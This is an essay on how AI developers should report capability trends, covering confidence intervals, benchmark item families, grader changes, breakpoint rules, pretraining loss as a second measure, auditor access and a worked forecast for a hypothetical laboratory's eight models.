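Many charts of AI results have no error bars, and those that do often don't explain them. Arawjo looked at recent charts from several developers in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. In almost all cases, the bars extended one standard error either way, a range that contains the true value only about 68% of the time. Scale AI's full leaderboard labeled its bars only as a "range". METR's page on time horizons was the only report Arawjo had seen with 95% intervals. Research papers are little better, since only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test.

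The label on error bars matters because readers compare the bars by eye. Suppose two models were tested on separate evaluation sets, their scores have equal standard errors, and their error bars just touch. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time if the bars show one standard error, but only about 0.6% of the time if they show 95% intervals.

Anthropic labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo points out that these bars could show a standard error or a confidence interval at any level. The words "within problems" also suggest that Anthropic resampled only attempts at the same problems, which would leave out the error from the choice of problems.

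Epoch AI sets a better example by publishing the frontier trend of its index with a table of each model's release date, score and 90% interval. OpenAI's o1-mini, for instance, has a release date of September 12, 2024, a score of 136.6 and an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. With this table, anyone can refit the line, leave out a model or move a break. Kinniment and colleagues also included a section of robustness checks in METR's November update, and appendices on task difficulty and on diagnostics for the time horizons.

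Both examples come from outside evaluators. When Anthropic first claimed a steeper slope in April, it published a chart without a table of scores or an interval for the slope ratio. It disclosed more in December, including individual scores on the AECI. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, so some of the three-point gap may come from the difference in configuration, which readers could not tell from the scores alone.

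In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey of how staff used the model. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the framing and found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

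One answer can matter in a survey of this kind. Suppose 20 people respond and none thinks the model could do a given job. The Wilson interval for the share of all such staff who think it could is 0% to 16%. If one of the 20 had in fact left the question blank but would have said yes, counting that yes would raise the upper end to 24%.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence, such as its own evaluations of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the original report to go on. It recommended a bigger sample, more finely graded answer options, different framing and other indicators that might give earlier warning.

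### Existing proposals

Several proposals would improve this practice, but most deal with a single score or a single model. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a short version of Miller's advice, recommends that evaluators report standard errors, allow for families of items, average over repeated runs, compare models item by item, and calculate in advance how many items they need. When comparing two models, they should also publish the correlation between the models' results, which Anthropic found to be between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. A laboratory could follow all of this advice for every release and still publish a misleading trend, because the advice doesn't cover changes of judge or items between releases.

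*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for the reports that companies publish with new models. It covers evaluations of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A reviewer gives one point for each criterion the report satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist, partly to find changes that companies could easily make. This kind of scoring would suit trend claims too, but STREAM grades each report separately, so two reports could both get full marks even if their evaluation scores weren't comparable.

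*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, proposes three measures that could be tracked over time: the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also published a first snapshot of all three. These figures can help explain what caused an acceleration, which test scores can't do, but a trend claim still needs to explain how the company measured the acceleration.

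Kaplan's December proposal would have companies track trends in a capability index, their models' ability to evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the numbers. The companies would still need rules for calculating each trend's slope and its error.

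Laws could require some disclosure, but the current ones may miss important models. 机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold for a frontier model. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that, and since June Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵. A reporting rule for trends could apply to anyone who cites a trend in a risk report or a stock-market filing, without a compute threshold.

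### Nine entries

The table below lists what a published claim about a capability trend should include. Each entry would let a reader detect, or at least allow for, a particular error.

| Entry | What the laboratory publishes | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Items and families | The number of each, and what the items in a family share | Intervals that are too short because items pass or fail together |
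| Changes to the set | The date, reason and rule for every addition, deletion and correction | False gains from choosing items after seeing results |
| Anchor items | Every model's score on the items that never changed | A bend in the trend that comes from new items |
| Grader | Its version, its dates of use, and its error rates on early and late models | Gains that come from a more lenient grader |
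| Test conditions | Attempts per item, tools and token budget for each model | Gains that come from better conditions |
| Slope | An interval from resampling families jointly for all models, and the kind of date used | A rate that so few models can't support |
| Breakpoint | The rule for placing a break, and when the laboratory adopted it | An acceleration found by trying many breaks |
| Evaluations run | Every evaluation run on each model, including unpublished ones | A gain that is only the largest of many |
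| Floor and ceiling | The share of items that nearly all recent models pass or fail | A false slowdown or a false jump |

For most entries, the laboratory only has to look up a count or a date, but the anchor scores need a little more care. An item with a corrected answer key counts as an anchor only if the laboratory has regraded all the old answers. The laboratory should also report how many anchors are left. After a few revisions there may be only 50, and a score of 60% on 50 items has an interval of almost 14 points either way.

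A developer has to set its rule for choosing breakpoints before it sees the results. One possible rule is to report the slope ratio for every breakpoint that leaves at least three models on each side. Anthropic's April chart had one or two models after the breakpoint, so under this rule the company would have had to wait for more releases before publishing a ratio.

Epoch AI's study of whether capabilities had accelerated is a good example of how to do the analysis. Epoch AI fitted eight trend shapes, from a single straight line to faster kinds of growth, and repeated the comparison with the data prepared in four ways. In one of these, it drew a line between successive record scores and read off a value for each day, which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same all four ways, which is more convincing than a single fit with one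 break in the trend.

The requirement to list every evaluation is the hardest to enforce, because outsiders can't see what a developer leaves out. Epoch AI reduces this problem in its index by combining the scores developers choose to publish with results from its own tests and independent leaderboards, which appear however well a model does. Outsiders can't do the same for internal evaluation sets, but a developer could register its list of evaluations before it tests a model, then mark any it dropped and explain why.

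### Releasing the results without the items

A laboratory can fill in all nine entries without publishing its items, but a suspicious reader may want more than the completed table. The most useful thing to release is a pass-fail matrix with a row for each item, a column for each model, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. Code numbers replace the names of items and families. For the eight-model example, the matrix has 1,600 cells and would fit on a page or two.

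With this matrix, an outsider could compare any two models item by item, resample the families jointly to get an interval for the slope, recalculate the trend on the anchor items, and count the items that no longer separate recent models. They could also see whether a 12-point jump came from all 40 families or from three of them. METR already does much the same. It keeps most of its tasks private but publishes models' results on them, and outside researchers have used those results to find the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, fit four types of growth curve, and test the effect of errors in human times.

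The matrix can't show whether the 1s and 0s are correct, whether later models had a larger token budget, or whether row 57 refers to the same question in every column. A laboratory can address the last problem by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its item file on the day it finishes the set. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and changing a single character in the file changes the code. The code reveals nothing about the questions, but an auditor who later sees the file can use it to confirm that the file is unchanged.

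For a capability index, a laboratory could release the estimated difficulty and discrimination of each internal benchmark. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, these two numbers and a model's ability determine its expected score. A model with an ability of 180 has an expected score of 98% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a discrimination of 0.1, so that benchmark hardly helps to measure the model. If 90 of the laboratory's 100 internal benchmarks were like this, readers would know that the newest score depended on the other ten. But difficulty estimates summarize the matrix and don't show which benchmarks tend to move together.

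Some evidence is too sensitive for any of these methods. Auditors can examine it on the public's behalf, provided that they can describe the limits of what they publish. In its assessment of Anthropic's pace, METR agreed that the company could redact non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on what was redacted. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

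For its earlier review of the February risk report, METR also drew on its previous review of another Anthropic report. For that previous review, it had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting independent evaluators, according to 机器之心, and Anthropic plans to give them access comparable to what its internal risk teams have.

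An auditor with that access could fill in the nine entries even if the company published none of them. For example, the auditor could report that the judge changed once, in March, and that they have seen all eight models rescored. This would reveal no test items or research secrets, and it would be more useful to a forecaster than a general assurance that the trend is sound.

Cost is the more practical objection. In the eight-model example, estimating the judge's error rates takes 30 human marks per model, or 240 in all. At 20 minutes each, the marking takes an expert two weeks, compared with most of a year to write the items. Rerunning old models costs more, especially on tasks that take an agent many hours, and some models are no longer available. A laboratory can limit the cost by rerunning only the anchor items, or only one old model. Even that may be too expensive for small organisations,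 but companies that cite trends to investors and governments can afford it.

Leakage is a more serious objection for the newest models. A dated score for an unreleased model shows competitors how far ahead a company is, and a list of evaluations hints at what it is working on. A company could publish the matrix for released models and show the rest only to auditors. This would keep some of the most informative data from the public, since including unreleased models raised METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Publishing internal results a few months late would be a reasonable compromise for tracking a long-run trend, but not for checking whether a safety threshold has just been crossed.

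A strict standard that requires laboratories to list every evaluation could also give staff a reason to call early runs "debugging" and leave them off. An auditor with access to the computing logs could check for this.

### Pretraining loss as a second measure

A laboratory can also publish a model's pretraining loss, a measure of progress that needs no test items. Before a model learns to answer questions or carry out tasks, its developer trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score these predictions. The score for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these scores. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities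 of 50%, 25% and 80%, the scores are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. A lower loss means better predictions.

The average loss per token has very little item-sampling error, because each token is a small test. Suppose the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5. On a text of a million tokens, the standard error of the average would be only 0.0015 if the tokens were independent. But tokens from the same file resemble each other, much as items in a family do, and with a design effect of 100 the standard error would be 0.015. Much of this error cancels when successive models are compared on the same text. The measure also has no judge that could be replaced or answer key that could be corrected, and unlike a pass rate, it doesn't reach a maximum score.

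In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent and proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on development. The disclosure is a useful precedent because companies have long kept these numbers secret.

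Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's analysis put the factor at roughly four to ten and found no comparable acceleration in the ECI. Measuring loss precisely doesn't settle how large a step in capability is, because a sevenfold change on one scale can go with a much smaller change on another. The later line also depends on a few models.

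Small technical choices can also affect a loss trend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so average loss per token may not be comparable across the change. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Anyone publishing a loss trend should therefore state the size, source and date of the text and whether the company corrected for the tokenizer.

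Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve and several objections to using loss as a limit. The main objection is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's post. Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

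| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | Anthropic | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points on the AECI in eight months with no change in loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability but not its maximum.

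Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of models' progress does not show up in their loss. It predicts ECI from loss and release date for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of that pace would have continued even if loss had not improved.

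Ivanov measured loss on code, on web text and on a mixture of other data, and the choice of data hardly affected the result. This partly answers the objection that OpenAI used only code. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to models from the leading companies, which may divide their effort differently between the stages of training.

Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse if a limit depended on it. For instance, changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training can raise the loss without harming the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. This is a strong objection to a limit based on loss, but it matters less for a published trend that triggers no restriction.

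Loss is most useful alongside test scores. If both start improving faster, the choice of benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because it has no effect on loss. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It later fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for the unreleased November model, a rate of about 0.043 a year, or 2.4 times as fast. These are rough slopes between pairs of models, and the later one depends on a single unreleased model, but they still support the view that Anthropic's pace has increased.

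If test scores rise while loss stays flat, as with the three Sonnets, the gain came from something after pretraining. It could be a real improvement from reinforcement learning or the result of training aimed at the tests. A reader needs the nine entries and results on unfamiliar work to tell which.

### The table for the eight models

The hypothetical laboratory with 200 items could fill in the table like this. The counts in the last row, the judge's error rates, the family descriptions and the list of evaluations are assumptions added for this example.

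| Entry | The laboratory's answer |
|---|---|
| Items and families | 200 items in 40 families of five; each family uses one data set or one piece of software |
| Changes to the set | None since before the test of Model A |
| Anchor items | All 200 |
| Grader | Programs for 150 items and one LLM judge for 50; in 240 checked answers, the judge passed 6% of wrong answers and failed 5% of correct ones |
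| Test conditions | One attempt per item; the same tools and token budget for all models |
| Slope | 23.2 points a year, 95% interval 21 to 25, by release date |
| Breakpoint | No break claimed; any future break needs three models on each side |
| Evaluations run | Three, all published |
| Floor and ceiling | Models F, G and H all passed 84 items; no model has passed 34 |

Over the next few years, the 84 easy items in the last row will add almost nothing to the measurement of new models, so most of the information will come from the other 116. The 34 unsolved items may be hard or faulty, and someone should check their answer keys before a model's score nears 83%, the highest score possible without passing any of them.

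### A forecast for next year's model

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the score of a model released one year after Model H, on the same 200 items. The straight line through the percentages gives 94%, but gains shrink as scores approach 100%. A line fitted to the log odds, which rise by 1.03 a year, gives log odds of 1.93, or a score of 87%.

The forecaster next lists what could make the prediction wrong and gives each possibility a typical size in log odds. Chance error in the fitted line and in the next score contributes about 0.19, assuming that two models' item results have a correlation of 0.5. If the forecaster has only the chart, the rest is guesswork. METR's January revision made its trend since 2023 about a quarter steeper, so a quarter of a year's gain, or 0.25, is a fair allowance for unknown changes to the items. Suppose the forecaster also allows 0.25 for unknown changes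 in tools and budgets, 0.15 for a change of judge, and 0.15 for the chance that the laboratory picked its most impressive evaluation. If these errors are independent, their squares add up:

√(0.19² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.45.

Converted back to scores, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 94%. Each answer in the laboratory's table then removes one allowance.

| What the forecaster has learned so far | 95% interval for next year's score |
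|---|---|
| The eight scores and their dates | 74% to 94% |
| No item has changed | 77% to 94% |
| The judge has stayed the same | 78% to 93% |
| Tools and budgets have stayed the same | 81% to 92% |
| The laboratory has published every evaluation | 83% to 91% |

The interval shrinks from 20 to 8 percentage points without the laboratory having to write any new items. This reduces the forecaster's possible error from as much as ten months of progress in either direction to about four.

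Disclosure can also widen the interval. Suppose the laboratory reports that it gave Models G and H four times the token budget of the earlier models and never reran the earlier models with the larger budget. The forecaster might then raise the allowance for test conditions from 0.25 to 0.40. Even if every other answer were reassuring, the interval would go back to 74% to 94%. The wider interval is better because the forecaster now knows that part of the slope may come from the budget.

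Reviewing the unsolved items for errors can change the forecast. If a review finds that ten of the 34 unsolved items have wrong answer keys, a model that passes every sound item will score 95%. Refitting the trend with that ceiling lowers the central forecast to 85%, with an interval of 81% to 88%.

The breakpoint rule prevents a forecaster from presenting a faster recent trend on its own. Models F, G and H improved faster than the earlier ones, and a line through those three alone predicts 90%. But the interval for that prediction runs from 82% to 95%, which includes the original forecast. Under the laboratory's rule, three models would be enough to report a break, so it could publish this slope. It would also have to publish the ratios for the other permitted breaks, so readers could see how much the answer varied.

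Knowing that the items come in families hardly changes the forecast for the same 200 items, because the eight scores already lie close to the fitted line. It matters if the laboratory writes 200 new items of the same kind for next year's test. If the items were independent, the interval for the new set would be 80% to 92%. With 40 families of five and a correlation of 0.5 within each family, it would be 77% to 94%, almost as wide as the forecaster's original interval.

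All of these intervals assume the models keep improving at the same pace. If the pace doubled, as the slope of the AECI roughly did at Anthropic, next year's model would score about 95%. If it halved, the score would be about 80%. Both scores are outside the narrowest interval, and a laboratory can't rule out either change in pace by describing its past tests more fully. A forecaster has to judge separately how likely such a change is, using evidence such as pretraining loss, spending on computing power and the share of research that AI performs.
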